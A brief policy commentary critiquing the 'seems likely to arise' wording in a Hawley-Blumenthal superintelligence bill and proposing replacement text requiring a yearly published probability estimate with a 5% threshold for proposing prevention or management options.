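Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires options for dealing with superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". The phrase leaves open who has to find it likely and over what period. It may also come too late as a precaution, because "likely" usually means more probable than not, and a government may want a plan for a disaster with a 10% chance. The duty could instead read:

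> This paragraph assumes that somebody could build a system that meets the definition of artificial superintelligence in section 3. It does not assume that such a system exists or that anyone will build one. In each yearly plan, the Secretary shall publish the estimated probability that such a system will exist at any time in the following ten years. If the estimate is 5% or more, the Secretary shall propose options for preventing or managing the development of such systems.

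If superintelligence is impossible, this version requires the department to make one estimate a year, and the other work stops once the estimate falls below 5%. If a system already meets the definition, the probability is 100% and the duty applies immediately. A senator who thinks AGI will never be built can vote for the provision without endorsing a forecast, and one who thinks AGI is impossible can see which sentence to delete.

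The 5% threshold is a political choice, and a Secretary who wanted to avoid the work could publish an estimate of 4%. The original wording allows the same evasion, since a Secretary could decide that superintelligence didn't seem likely. But with a published number, Congress and outside forecasters could ask how the Secretary arrived at it.
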